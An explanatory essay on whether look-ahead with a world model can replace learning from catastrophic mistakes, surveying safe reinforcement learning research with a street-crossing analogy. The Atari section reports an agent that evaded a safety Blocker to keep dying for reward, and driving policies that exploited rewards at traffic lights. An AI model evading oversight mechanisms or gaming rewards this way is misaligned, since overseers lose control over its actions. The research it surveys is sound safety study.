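# Whether looking ahead can replace learning from costly mistakes

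## The street-crossing analogy and the two ways of staying safe

Trial-and-error learning means changing one's behaviour according to the outcomes of actions one has taken. Look-ahead means predicting the outcomes of possible actions and choosing by those predictions. Either can keep an agent, such as a person, rat, delivery robot or program, out of danger, and psychologists and engineers have compared the two since at least the 1940s. The comparison matters most where mistakes have serious consequences, because an agent that learns only by trial and error has to make mistakes in order to learn, while one that can foresee a mistake may be able to avoid it.

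A pedestrian can learn to cross a street safely by being hit by cars, or can avoid being hit by looking ahead. The first kind of pedestrian steps off the kerb whenever the far side looks attractive. Cars occasionally hit this pedestrian, who becomes a little less likely to step out near cars after recovering from each collision, and who crosses well after enough of them. The second kind stops, sees that a car will arrive in three seconds and that crossing takes five, and decides to wait without ever having been hit.

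The comparison is informal and has no single source. *Toward General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives crossing a busy street as an everyday example of reasoning with an internal model of the world. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* uses a similar example, in which people avoid a moving train without ever having tested what it would do to them. The underlying idea is much older. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking works by running a small-scale model of events. With such a model, an engineer can find out whether a bridge will carry a train without repeatedly building bridges and sending trains over them. Craik thought that animals have a more limited form of this ability, which "leads to avoidance instead of repeated bitter experience". This was a hypothesis, and Craik admitted that the physiological evidence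 for it was scanty.

The pedestrian who learns by being hit is a somewhat unrealistic example, because children learn about traffic from adults, who hold their hands and tell them what cars do. But one common way to train machines is to let them fail, sometimes in more accidents than a person could survive.

### The parts of a street crossing

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn what to do by trying things, has terms that fit both pedestrians. Sutton and Barto set them out in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook on the subject. The agent is whatever makes the choices, here the pedestrian. The state is the situation as far as the agent has information about it, such as the width of the road and the distance and speed of the nearest car. An action is anything the agent can do next, such as stepping out or waiting. The simulated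 walker in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) also adjusts its movement in the middle of the road and sometimes retreats, and it works throughout from uncertain estimates of how the vehicles are moving.

The reward is a number that the agent receives at each step, showing how good or bad things have just become. A designer might award 1 for reaching the far side and subtract 0.01 for every second of waiting and 1,000 for a collision. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. Under this scheme, about a thousand later crossings would make up for a collision, but a living pedestrian may never cross again. A catastrophe is an outcome like this, so bad or so lasting that later good performance cannot make up for it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to software, where prediction before action matters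 most for actions that nobody can undo.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, *a* = π(*s*), for instance "step out unless a car is within sixty metres". A world model is whatever the agent uses to predict the next state from the current state and an action, *s*′ = *f*(*s*, *a*), for instance that a car will hit you if you step out now. An agent can act from a policy alone, but to act from a world model it also needs a way to rate the predicted outcomes and to search among its possible actions.

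Researchers do not agree on how much a world model has to contain, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) documents the variety of usage. In *World Models*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2026) asks for a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention in abstract terms, without every detail. Meta AI illustrates which details can be left out with the example of a driver, who has to anticipate the other cars but can ignore the leaves on the roadside trees. The street-crossing analogy needs a broad sense of the term, because a pedestrian may get by with a model as simple as "cars keep going at the speed they are going". Craik would have accepted this as a model, since he required a model to work like its object in the respects that matter, but not to look like it. Lord Kelvin's machine for predicting tides, for example, was a set of pulleys on levers. Craik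 added that every such model must break down somewhere because it differs from its object.

### Acting with a model and without one

A model-free agent uses no world model. In the textbook version it stores a number for each action in each state, its value, which is a running estimate of all the reward that will follow. After every action the agent corrects the number by the size of its error:

new value = old value + α × (reward + value of the next state − old value)

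Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how large a correction the agent makes. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, describe these values as a cached summary of past experience. Choosing an action then takes little computation, since the agent just picks the one with the highest value. A model-based agent computes the values afresh by simulating candidate actions in its world model and adding up the expected rewards. This takes time, and the model's errors accumulate the further ahead the agent simulates.

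A model-free agent also predicts the future, since its stored value is a prediction of reward. Once trained, it may wait at the kerb exactly as the watchful pedestrian does, and an onlooker could not tell them apart until something changed. Suppose the council makes a one-way street two-way and puts up a sign. A pedestrian with a world model reads the sign and starts looking both ways. A purely model-free pedestrian has stored a high value for glancing one way and stepping out, and only a bad outcome, not the sign, will lower it. Drummond and Niv make the same point with a blocked road. They explain that the stored value is a sum and the agent has kept no record of its parts, so it cannot remove the part that the news has made false. Quanta Magazine reports a similar failure in a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan. Its performance collapsed when researchers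 blocked 1% of the streets at random, which suggests that it had never built a consistent map.

Animals do both. In the standard experiment, rats learn to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then puts them off the food, for instance by injecting them with lithium chloride after they eat it, which makes them ill. The rats are then tested with the lever but given no food, so they can rely only on what they already know. Rats with moderate training press much less, but rats with long training keep pressing for food they no longer want. Balleine and colleagues found both patterns in a single sequence, in which hungry rats had learned to press a lever and then pull a chain. After the rats had eaten their fill, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain far less. Drummond and Niv suggest, as one possible explanation, that planning is more reliable close to the outcome and that the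 brain falls back on habit further away. If people are at all similar, someone who has crossed their own street thousands of times may be looking ahead much less than they think.

Engineers disagree about which method to prefer. Pong (2018), in *TDM*, compares learning to ride a bicycle, which nobody does by studying physics, with finding the way across a city, where trial and error would take far too long. Pong's simulations showed much the same difference. A model-based method quickly learned to push an object to a target but stopped improving when the task was to make a four-legged robot walk. A model-free method learned to walk more slowly at first but ended up performing better. LeCun advises researchers to plan with a world model and to use reinforcement learning only when a plan fails to give the predicted outcome. Neither source settles much, because LeCun's advice comes from lecture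 slides and his laboratory builds such systems, while Pong's evidence is a handful of tasks from 2018. Riding a bicycle also differs from crossing a street in that a fall usually causes only a grazed knee, so a learner can fall dozens of times.

### Two senses of "reactive"

The word "reactive" is ambiguous here because it can describe both pedestrians, in opposite senses. In robotics it usually means responding without prediction. Jenkins's Brown University lecture *Autonomous Control Architectures* defines reactive control as a tight coupling of perception to action with no world model, no history and no look-ahead, and sums it up as "Don't think, (re)act". Rodney Brooks, who built robots on this principle in the 1980s, held that "the world is its own best model". Jenkins adds that most reinforcement learning aims at reactive policies, so the bruised pedestrian, once trained, would be a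 reactive system.

The usage is still current. In *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments*, Shen, Ou and colleagues (2026) call path planners reactive if they rely solely on current observations, and active if they predict where the obstacles will go. The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. *TASC* (2026), on service robots in crowds, describes one method as reactive even though it assumes each party will do half the work of avoiding the other, which is arguably already a crude prediction. Real pedestrians do not reliably do their half, and the method fails when they do not.

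In ordinary speech, someone who sees a car coming and stops has reacted to it. This sense fits the street-crossing comparison, in which the pedestrian avoids a danger on the spot by foreseeing it, with no earlier injury to learn from. Craik used the verb this way when he wrote of an organism that can "react to future situations before they arise". But a roboticist would call the same pedestrian the opposite of reactive, so "look-ahead" is the less ambiguous term.

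### Dennett's creatures

The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew nearly the same contrast in the 1990s in his account of how minds evolved, which he called the Tower of Generate and Test. *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) summarises its four levels. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn within their lifetimes, by trying actions in the world and repeating those that work. Popperian creatures try actions in an inner model and discard the bad ones there. Popper's phrase for this was that our theories can "die in our stead". Gregorian creatures use language and other social tools to draw on what others have found out. In these terms, the bruised pedestrian is Skinnerian and the watchful one is Popperian. The roboticist Alan Winfield notes in *Walterian creatures* (2007) that the Skinnerian method is fine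 as long as the creature isn't eaten while testing an action.

Godfrey-Smith thinks Dennett's standard for Popperian creatures is too low. In some discussions, Dennett includes any animal that uses information from its surroundings to filter its behaviour before acting, which would include fish. Classical conditioning, through which Pavlov's dogs learned to expect food at the sound of a bell, would meet that standard. But a dog can learn that one event predicts another without working out what would happen if it did something itself, and an inner trial requires working that out. Godfrey-Smith considers it unclear whether any animal besides humans meets this higher standard, though some mammals and birds may.

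The objection applies to crossing the street because a pedestrian who has learned only that engine noise comes before cars still lacks the inference from "a car is coming" to "if I walk, it will hit me". In an experiment that Godfrey-Smith recounts, Alex Taylor and colleagues used a puzzle box to test a similar inference. The problem was like seeing the wind shake fruit from a branch and realising that you could shake the branch yourself. Two-year-old children found the new action, but New Caledonian crows did not, although they learned well enough from rewards. Watching a car flatten a cardboard box and concluding that it could do the same to your own body seems to require the same kind of causal reasoning.

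Godfrey-Smith also doubts that there is a tower above the Skinnerian level. Imitation, mental maps, abstraction and causal reasoning look more like separate paths that sometimes rejoin: bees can map and abstract, while stingrays can at least imitate. Dennett was relaxed about such complaints. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) calls all four types "cartoons or caricatures" and places real creatures in between. One of his examples is a rat that gets sick after eating a new food and avoids it from then on. The rat needs one bad experience, whereas a strict Skinnerian would need several and a Popperian might need none. Dennett regards this kind of learning as a simple substitute for a proper model, and easy to trick.

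### What "replace" could mean

The statement that looking ahead can replace learning from accidents could mean that the agent needs no accident of its own, that nobody needs to have had one, or that the agent needs no learning at all because whatever it must know is built in. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another, so the later sections test each one.

An agent can avoid mistakes by copying others who have already made them. Godfrey-Smith describes a model by Alan Rogers in which imitators enter a population of trial-and-error learners. At first the imitators do better, because they get the right behaviour without going through the trials themselves. As they multiply and the environment changes, more and more of them copy behaviour that is out of date. At equilibrium, the population's average fitness is no higher than when everyone learned by trial and error. The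 model is simple, but it gives a reason to ask who had the accidents that any accident-free learner avoided.

Craik's engineer can tell that a bridge of a new design would fall, even if none has fallen before. The calculation still depends on what people have learned about loads and materials. By contrast, an animal that shrinks from a danger at its first encounter may have learned nothing about it, but natural selection produced that inborn response through the deaths of animals that lacked it.

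## How many accidents trial-and-error learning needs

Suppose a model-free pedestrian stores one value for crossing without looking. The value is 1, because every crossing so far has gone well and earned a reward of 1. Waiting at the kerb earns 0, and the learning rate α is 0.1. Then a car hits the pedestrian, which gives a reward of −1,000 and ends the attempt, so no later reward follows. The error is −1,000 + 0 − 1 = −1,001, a tenth of that is −100.1, and the new value is 1 − 100.1 = −99.1.

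One accident is enough to change the behaviour, but the change is too broad. Since −99.1 is far below 0, the pedestrian now stays on the kerb whether the road is busy or empty. The single stored number covers both cases, and the accident alone doesn't show whether the car, the rain or the colour of the pedestrian's coat mattered.

A pedestrian who never crosses never finds out that the value is too low. For this reason, designers usually make a learning agent take a random action now and then, which is called exploration. After the accident, the gap between the stored value and 1 is 100.1. Each unharmed crossing closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the value climbs back above 0 after 44 unharmed crossings. If the pedestrian tries crossing on one visit to the kerb in twenty, this takes about 880 visits. The pedestrian, who has still learned nothing about cars, then goes back to crossing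 without looking.

To learn about cars, the agent has to store separate values for a clear road and a busy one and gather experience of each. An accident then lowers only the value for the busy road. But finer distinctions need more accidents. Ten bands of distance and five of speed make fifty situations, and an agent that keeps its values in a plain table learns nothing about one situation from a collision in another. A neural network, which estimates the value from features of the situation, can apply what it learns from one collision to similar situations, but it still needs that first collision. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) states that a model-free agent without prior knowledge will avoid a catastrophic action only if it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the result.

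### When accidents are rare

Most careless crossings end safely, so their danger is hard to learn from experience. If one careless crossing in 1,000 ends in an accident, about 37% of pedestrians who make 1,000 such crossings will have no accident (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 0.37). Their stored value for crossing carelessly stays at 1, and in their own experience it is better than looking first, because looking takes time.

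The others do not learn an accurate value either. Here a careless crossing is worth 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,000 = −0.001 on average, slightly worse than waiting. With α at 0.1, the stored value is almost never close to this average. If the pedestrian keeps crossing, the value stays negative for a few dozen crossings after each accident, then is positive for most of the time until the next one. A smaller learning rate averages over a longer past but also gives each accident less weight. At α = 0.001, the same accident lowers the value from 1 to −0.001, and a single unharmed crossing raises it above zero again.

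Showing that a behaviour is safe takes even more trials. If the true accident rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without an accident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, this chance must fall to 5%, which takes about 3/*p* accident-free trials. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that means about 300,000 trials, or about 205 years for someone who crosses a road four times a day. If one accident happens during the trials, the number needed rises to roughly 474,000.

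Driving is in this range. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) quotes a human rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States, and as much as one per 24,800 km in San Francisco. By the same arithmetic, a car would have to cover 2.4 million km without a crash to show that it crashes less often than the national rate, or about 74,000 km for the San Francisco rate. A manufacturer with a large fleet can drive such distances, but a single learner relying on its own accidents cannot, so it has practically no way to tell a rare danger from no danger.

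### Counting catastrophes in Atari games

Computer games are convenient for counting accidents because the accidents do no real harm. Saunders and colleagues ran the learning algorithms of their day on three Atari games and treated one event in each game as a catastrophe. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner losing a life on the first level. The player could still avert each of these events at the last moment.

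Agents that trained without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong figure means little by itself, because agents have no reason to avoid the bottom of the screen in the ordinary game. In the other two games, the agents did have a reason to avoid catastrophes, but they never became good enough to do so.

Penalizing agents for catastrophes made catastrophes much rarer in Saunders and colleagues' experiments, but the rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the three games. In Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty well above the most that an agent could earn in an episode, so that no later success could make up for a catastrophe. They could not do this in Space Invaders, because the algorithm clipped every reward to 1 or −1.

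Human intervention worked better. For the first few hours of training, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones. A separate network, the Blocker, learned to imitate these decisions and then took over permanently. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

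An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker failed because the agent learned to get around it. The agent could increase its score by dying at the right moment, which let it repeat part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent had found another way by trial and error. It stood in the top right corner of the screen and waited for the Coyote, in a position that the Blocker presumably did not classify as dangerous. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

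The human labour is also hard to scale up. Saunders and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the time a person needs per observation, the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and the number of attempts the Blocker has to see. In Pong this comes to 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The total was that low only because a fresh agent tried the forbidden action so often. An agent that is already careful gives its overseer very few examples of danger. After the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden action, it made about one attempt in 100,000 observations, and at that rate the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player can walk off ledges in many different rooms, they expected at least a year of watching.

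### Forgetting a danger by avoiding it

A huge penalty can fail to stop an agent that has already received it. One possible reason is that the agent picks its actions partly at random and occasionally picks a bad one. Saunders and colleagues tested this in Pong with a trained agent under the Blocker's supervision. They switched the randomness and the learning on and off and counted the catastrophes the agent attempted. The Blocker stopped every attempt, so the counts show how many catastrophes the agent would have caused without it.

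| Choice of action | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by learned probabilities | On | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | On | 0.079 |
| Random, by learned probabilities | Off | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | Off | 0 |

Removing the randomness while learning was on made the attempts more frequent, which suggests that randomness was not the main cause. The attempts fell only when the researchers switched learning off. In an agent that had mastered the game, the probability of taking the catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. The researchers concluded that the agent was forgetting the danger and had to encounter it again from time to time. Switching learning off is a poor solution because the agent can then no longer adapt to anything new. The zero in the last row also comes from a finite number of episodes,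 so the same arithmetic applies to it as to the 300,000 crossings.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first circulated in 2016) explains how this happens. An agent that stores its values in a table changes its estimate for a dangerous action only when it tries that action again. A network stores all its values in the same set of weights, so training on one situation can shift its estimates for others. The network trains on stored experiences, often only the most recent ones. Once the agent learns to avoid cars, safe crossings replace the collisions in the store. Even if the agent kept every experience, collisions would become a vanishing share of the total. With few or no collisions to hold it down, the network's value for stepping in front of a car drifts upwards until the agent steps out again. Lipton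 and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians periodically to remember to avoid them.

The effect appears in a very simple game built to demonstrate it. A player stands on a slope that rises to the right. It receives more reward the higher it stands, but dies if it goes over either edge. Each move shifts the player left or right by a hundredth of the hill's width, plus some noise. A good policy is to move right below a certain point and left above it. A standard deep Q-network, a common type of model-free agent, learned such a policy quickly, but with further training it switched to always moving right and died periodically.

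Their remedy is a second network, the "fear model", which estimates the probability that a situation will lead to a catastrophe within a fixed number of moves. After each catastrophe, the agent files the last few situations before it in a store of danger states, and it files earlier, uneventful situations in a store of safe ones. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both stores, so the dangers never become a negligible share of its data, however long ago they occurred. The main network then learns towards a reduced target:

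target = reward + value of the best next action − λ × fear of the next state

Here λ sets the weight given to the fear. The value of a situation near the edge stays low even if the agent has not been in it for a long time.

In the slope game, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Lipton and colleagues also tried a simpler method, replaying catastrophes more often to the ordinary agent, but this didn't help. They suspect that the agent needs to recognize a danger zone, the set of situations shortly before an accident, and not only remember the accident. In Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road full of cars, the ordinary agent earned no reward in its few thousand episodes, while the agent with a fear model learned to cross. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, the fear model raised the score but left the rate of catastrophes about the same.

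A penalty for fear could make an agent too timid to do its job. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, a penalty of weight λ based on a perfectly accurate fear model lowers the agent's average reward by at most λε. The guarantee is weak where good performance requires getting close to danger, as in their example of a robot barber that gives a closer shave the harder it presses.

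The fear model makes a prediction, but this is not quite look-ahead, because the model only links a situation with what tends to follow it, as Pavlov's dogs did. It learns from catastrophes the agent has actually had, so it can stop the agent from repeating an accident but cannot prevent the first few.

### What current methods still cost

The standard approach in safe reinforcement learning is now to give the agent a cost signal for accidents, separate from the reward. The agent must maximise the reward while keeping the expected cost of an episode within a budget, so some violations are allowed. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that many algorithms meet even this standard only once training has finished.

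*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) reports the average cost per step over five million steps of training for simulated robots that move around hazards. On the task of steering a point-shaped robot to a series of goals, the paper's own method averaged 0.0133 units per step, or about 66,500 over all of training. A method that ignored safety averaged 0.0515, or about 257,500, and the other safe methods fell in between. The lowest average in the comparison, on a task of pushing an object, still comes to about 35,500. These units are not separate accidents, since a robot that stays inside a hazard can keep adding to the total. By the end of training, however, the same robot incurred only 1.5 units in a whole episode.

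The agent in Latyshev and colleagues' method plans with a world model but still commits violations early on, so planning alone does not prevent them. The agent must learn the model, and the researchers note that learning an accurate one means encountering potentially unsafe states.

Comparisons of finished agents leave out the accidents that happened during training. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained agents for 500 million steps per run and measured how far four safe methods exceeded the budget during training. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to move forward without breaking a speed limit. All four methods were within the budget at the end, but three had exceeded it during training, one of them by more than the budget itself on average. The method that exceeded it most also learned fastest on average. On two navigation tasks, every method committed noticeable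 violations, because the agent "must first discover which behaviors are unsafe before it can avoid them". On two other tasks, no method ever exceeded the budget, but even an agent that ignored costs stayed within it.

Forgetting also remains a problem. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to do a sequence of everyday tasks without tipping over a nearby coffee mug. The rule about the mug never changed, but under constrained policy optimisation, an established safe learning method, violations rose sharply when the task switched from a tap to a button, and again when the button task returned.

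Coursey and colleagues reduced violations with a method that penalises the agent for tipping the mug and discourages changes to the weights that mattered in earlier tasks. The average total violation score fell from about 112,000 for an ordinary agent to about 25,000, but the success rate fell from 89% to 14%. Another safe method lowered the score to about 18,000 and succeeded 1% of the time. These averages come from five runs that varied enormously, so the exact ratios are unreliable. Still, the pattern resembles that of the pedestrian with a value of −99.1, who avoids accidents by no longer crossing.

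Some recent methods do stay within the budget from start to finish. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) achieved this on several simulated tasks and on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a row of tyres. Their agent starts with a cautious policy that is already safe, which someone has to supply, and returns control to that policy whenever a pessimistic forecast reaches the budget. Vignola and colleagues regard safe exploration without any prior knowledge as ill-posed, because nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about how the world behaves.

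### The case for trial and error

The most practical defence of trial-and-error learning is that the accidents can happen in a simulator, where they hurt nobody and cost almost nothing. The simulator of Tomilin and colleagues runs about a million steps per second on its faster tasks using a single graphics processor, so five million steps of trial and error take about five seconds.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) describes a driving policy trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated traffic, in which copies of the policy drove among one another, without any human driving data. At the national crash rate given above, American drivers would have about 2,000 police-reported crashes over that distance, and a policy that starts out unable to drive must have had many more. In simulation, the trained policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

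Such training needs varied maps as well as distance. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies that used no human data had an at-fault collision rate of about 43% in one set of tests after training on 10 maps, about 6% after 1,000 maps, and about 4% after 50,000.

A policy can learn from a simulated accident only what the simulator and the reward contain. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies in a similar way on the map of a real city. The policies learned to exploit the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. More simulated driving would not obviously help, because the policies would still receive no penalty to learn from.

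Learning from outcomes does not always take thousands of trials. Dennett's rat learns from a single bad meal. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021), 300 people played a suite of 90 simple video games and generally finished within about 1,000 actions. A model-free network was more than 100 times less efficient than the players on 67 of the games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. It was still acting at random for much of the period in which people mastered a game.

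The researchers also built an agent that works out rules for what happens when two kinds of object touch, and seeks out contacts it has not yet seen. It came within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games. An agent like this may have to die once to learn that a certain creature is deadly, but not a thousand times. However, its designers gave it the concepts of objects, goals and physical contact, and people bring a lifetime of experience to a new game. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against model-free learning with little prior knowledge than against learning from outcomes in general.

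Experience can also correct a false belief, which more thinking based on that belief cannot do. The pedestrian who has come to fear every road learns that an empty one is harmless only by crossing it. The race car of Wendl and colleagues started with a policy from a simulator that did not match the real car exactly, and the policy was safe but overcautious. By driving the real car and learning from the results, the agent roughly doubled the reward while staying within its cost budget. Much of what it had to learn through this trial and error was that it could safely do more than its training in the simulator had suggested.

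## How looking ahead prevents an accident that has never happened

An agent with a world model can predict and avoid an accident it has never had. *Agents that imagine and plan* (Pascanu, Weber and colleagues, 2017) describes someone who is placing a glass on the edge of a table, imagines it falling and moves it. The person prevents the fall by using what they already know about how things behave near an edge, without learning anything new about glasses.

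### The look-ahead loop

Take the pedestrian with a car three seconds away and a road that takes five seconds to cross. Looking ahead involves six steps:

1. The pedestrian observes the road, the car and its speed.
2. They think of candidate actions, here stepping out now, or waiting four seconds and then crossing.
3. They roll each candidate forward in the world model, using each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. If they step out now, then after three seconds they are still in the road and the car has reached them.
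4. They mark every rollout that contains an accident. For this they need a rule that tells accidents from harmless outcomes, such as "a car and I are in the same place".
5. They reject the marked candidates and choose the best of the rest.
6. They carry out the first part of the chosen action, look again and start over.

Looking again after each action keeps prediction errors from building up. A prediction ten steps ahead rests on nine earlier predictions, but a fresh observation replaces them all. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot that does this. Its planner samples many action sequences, keeps those that the model predicts will end closest to an image of the goal, and samples again around them. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. The planner scores sequences only by their predicted distance from the goal, so it doesn't flag accidents. A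 designer who wants the robot to avoid them has to add a test for them.

Pascanu and colleagues tried a version of the loop on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so many moves are irreversible. Every level was new, and the agent could try it only once. Agents that imagined several futures before moving did considerably better than those that imagined none. Looking ahead helped them avoid failing the current level, but it didn't prevent every failure, because they still had to learn from earlier levels.

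### Planning at the moment of decision or in advance

An agent can run this loop whenever it has to act, or it can imagine outcomes earlier and store the results. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compares the two approaches. In decision-time planning, the agent uses its model to simulate what could follow from its current situation, picks an action and usually discards the values it has computed. In background planning, the agent uses imagined experience of many situations to improve its stored values or its policy. When it has to act, it only looks up the answer, as a model-free agent does.

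Planning at the kerb and practising in imagination catch different dangers. A pedestrian who plans at the kerb checks the actual car in front of them, even if they have never imagined one like it, whereas one who has practised in imagination depends on having imagined something similar. After reading the sign about the two-way street, the planner can use that information at the next crossing, but the other pedestrian must first practise again in imagination.

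Planning at decision time takes a lot of computation, and the agent may have little time. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) reports that planning with one small, fast world model takes 9,000 rollouts per planning step, or 45,000 calls to the model. A trained network that outputs the action directly needed 100 to 130 times less computation per decision, and it matched or exceeded the search's success rate in seven of eight comparisons. Planning with larger models can be much slower. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the V-JEPA 2 planner takes about 16 seconds per action, although it predicts only a compact summary of the scene, and planning with generated images takes about four minutes. Both take longer than the three seconds the pedestrian has.

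Background planning does this computation during training, when the agent also plans for situations it may never meet. Alver and Precup found that simple forms of decision-time planning performed worse than background planning, but that modern forms could match or beat it when the agent had to learn its model or transfer it to a new task. One reason they give is that a decision-time planner can still improve on its stored policy when it acts. Their experiments were small and measured reward, not accidents.

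### Irrecoverable states

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) starts with a picture of two cars approaching a pedestrian. Neither has hit anyone yet, but one is so fast and so close that it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. The other still has room to slow down. An agent that plans several steps ahead can slow down before braking can no longer prevent a collision.

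Thomas and colleagues turn this picture into definitions:

- A safety violation is a state on a list that an engineer supplies, for instance "the car is touching a person".
- An irrecoverable state is not on the list, but every possible sequence of actions leads from it to a state that is.
- A state is unsafe if it is a violation or irrecoverable, and otherwise safe.

Every safe state therefore offers at least one action that leads to another safe state, because a state without one would be irrecoverable. An agent that always picks such an action never has an accident.

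Roboticists have a similar concept, the inevitable collision state, in which every path a robot could take eventually hits something. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) applies it to fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air when a mountainside is ahead. Finding a single collision-free path is enough to show that an aircraft is not in such a state.

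The agent uses its model to work out which states are irrecoverable, so the engineer does not have to list them. Which states these are depends on how the system moves (for a car, on its brakes and the road surface, among other things). Thomas and colleagues assume that every irrecoverable state leads to an accident within a fixed number of steps, *H*\*, whatever the agent does. For the car, *H*\* is at most the time it takes to stop. Under this assumption, an agent with a perfect model can recognise an irrecoverable state by checking whether every continuation contains an accident within *H*\* steps.

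The assumption excludes dangers that take arbitrarily long to show. In Sokoban, pushing a box into the wrong corner can immediately make the level unsolvable, but the player can keep moving other boxes for as long as the game allows. A planner that looks ten moves ahead for a visible failure would find nothing wrong.

### How large the penalty must be

Thomas and colleagues use background planning. Their agent trains a policy on imagined rollouts in which accidents carry a penalty, and they work out how large the penalty must be for the best policy to be safe. An agent that enters a state on the list stays there for ever and receives a reward of −*C* at every step. All other rewards lie between *r*_min and *r*_max. Later rewards count for less. A reward *n* steps away counts γⁿ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

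The derivation compares the worst outcome of a safe action with the best outcome of an unsafe one. After a safe action, the agent can stay safe for ever. Even if it receives the lowest reward at every step, the total is *r*_min + γ*r*_min + γ²*r*_min + …, which equals *r*_min/(1 − γ). After an unsafe action, an accident follows within *H*\* steps. At best, the agent receives the highest reward for *H*\* steps and −*C* at every step from then on, which adds up to

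[*r*_max(1 − γ^*H*\*) − *C*γ^*H*\*] / (1 − γ)

The safe action is better whenever this is less than *r*_min/(1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and solving for *C* gives the condition

*C* > (*r*_max − *r*_min)/γ^*H*\* − *r*_max

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that γ is 0.99. If *H*\* is 10, *C* must exceed about 0.11. The ten steps before the accident are worth at most 9.56 in total. At the threshold, the discounted penalty cancels this exactly, leaving 0, the least that a safe action can bring. *C* must exceed about 1.73 if *H*\* is 100 and about 151 if *H*\* is 500. The penalty has to grow with *H*\* because a later accident is discounted more and the agent can collect more reward before it happens.

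The first two thresholds are surprisingly low. Since the agent incurs *C* at every step after the accident, 0.11 adds up to about 11, far less than the 1,000 in the street-crossing example. The heavy penalty in Saunders and colleagues' Pong experiment probably failed because their agent's estimates kept drifting, not because of the penalty's size. The condition applies to an agent that knows the true value of every action.

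*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves a related result for agents that get a bonus for keeping their actions varied. For any level of risk a designer will accept, a large enough penalty keeps the best policy's risk within that level.

### What the safety theorem assumes

A real agent has to learn how the world behaves, and its model will contain errors. Thomas and colleagues therefore let the model predict a set of possible next states instead of a single one. They call the model calibrated if the true next state is always in the set, for every state and every action. The agent then values an action by assuming the worst state in the set and its own best response to it:

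pessimistic value = reward + γ × value of the best next action in the worst predicted state

Since the truth is always in the set, the pessimistic value is never higher than the true value. By the safety theorem, if *C* satisfies the condition above and at least one action in a given state has a pessimistic value of *r*_min/(1 − γ) or more, then the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe. This is because the true value of any unsafe action is below *r*_min/(1 − γ), so its pessimistic value is too, and it can't be the highest. With rewards between 0 and 1, this threshold is zero.

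The theorem gives no guarantee for a state in which no action reaches the bar. Thomas and colleagues expect this to happen far from the states the agent has observed, where the set may have to be very large to guarantee that it contains the truth. A pedestrian who has never seen an icy road would have to allow for cars that brake normally and cars that don't brake at all, and might find no crossing that is safe in every case.

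Calibration is the most demanding assumption because it has to hold everywhere. If the set of predicted outcomes leaves out the true one, the agent may accept an action that kills the agent. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns of optimistic models, which predict harmless outcomes for unsafe actions and so delay intervention when it is most needed.

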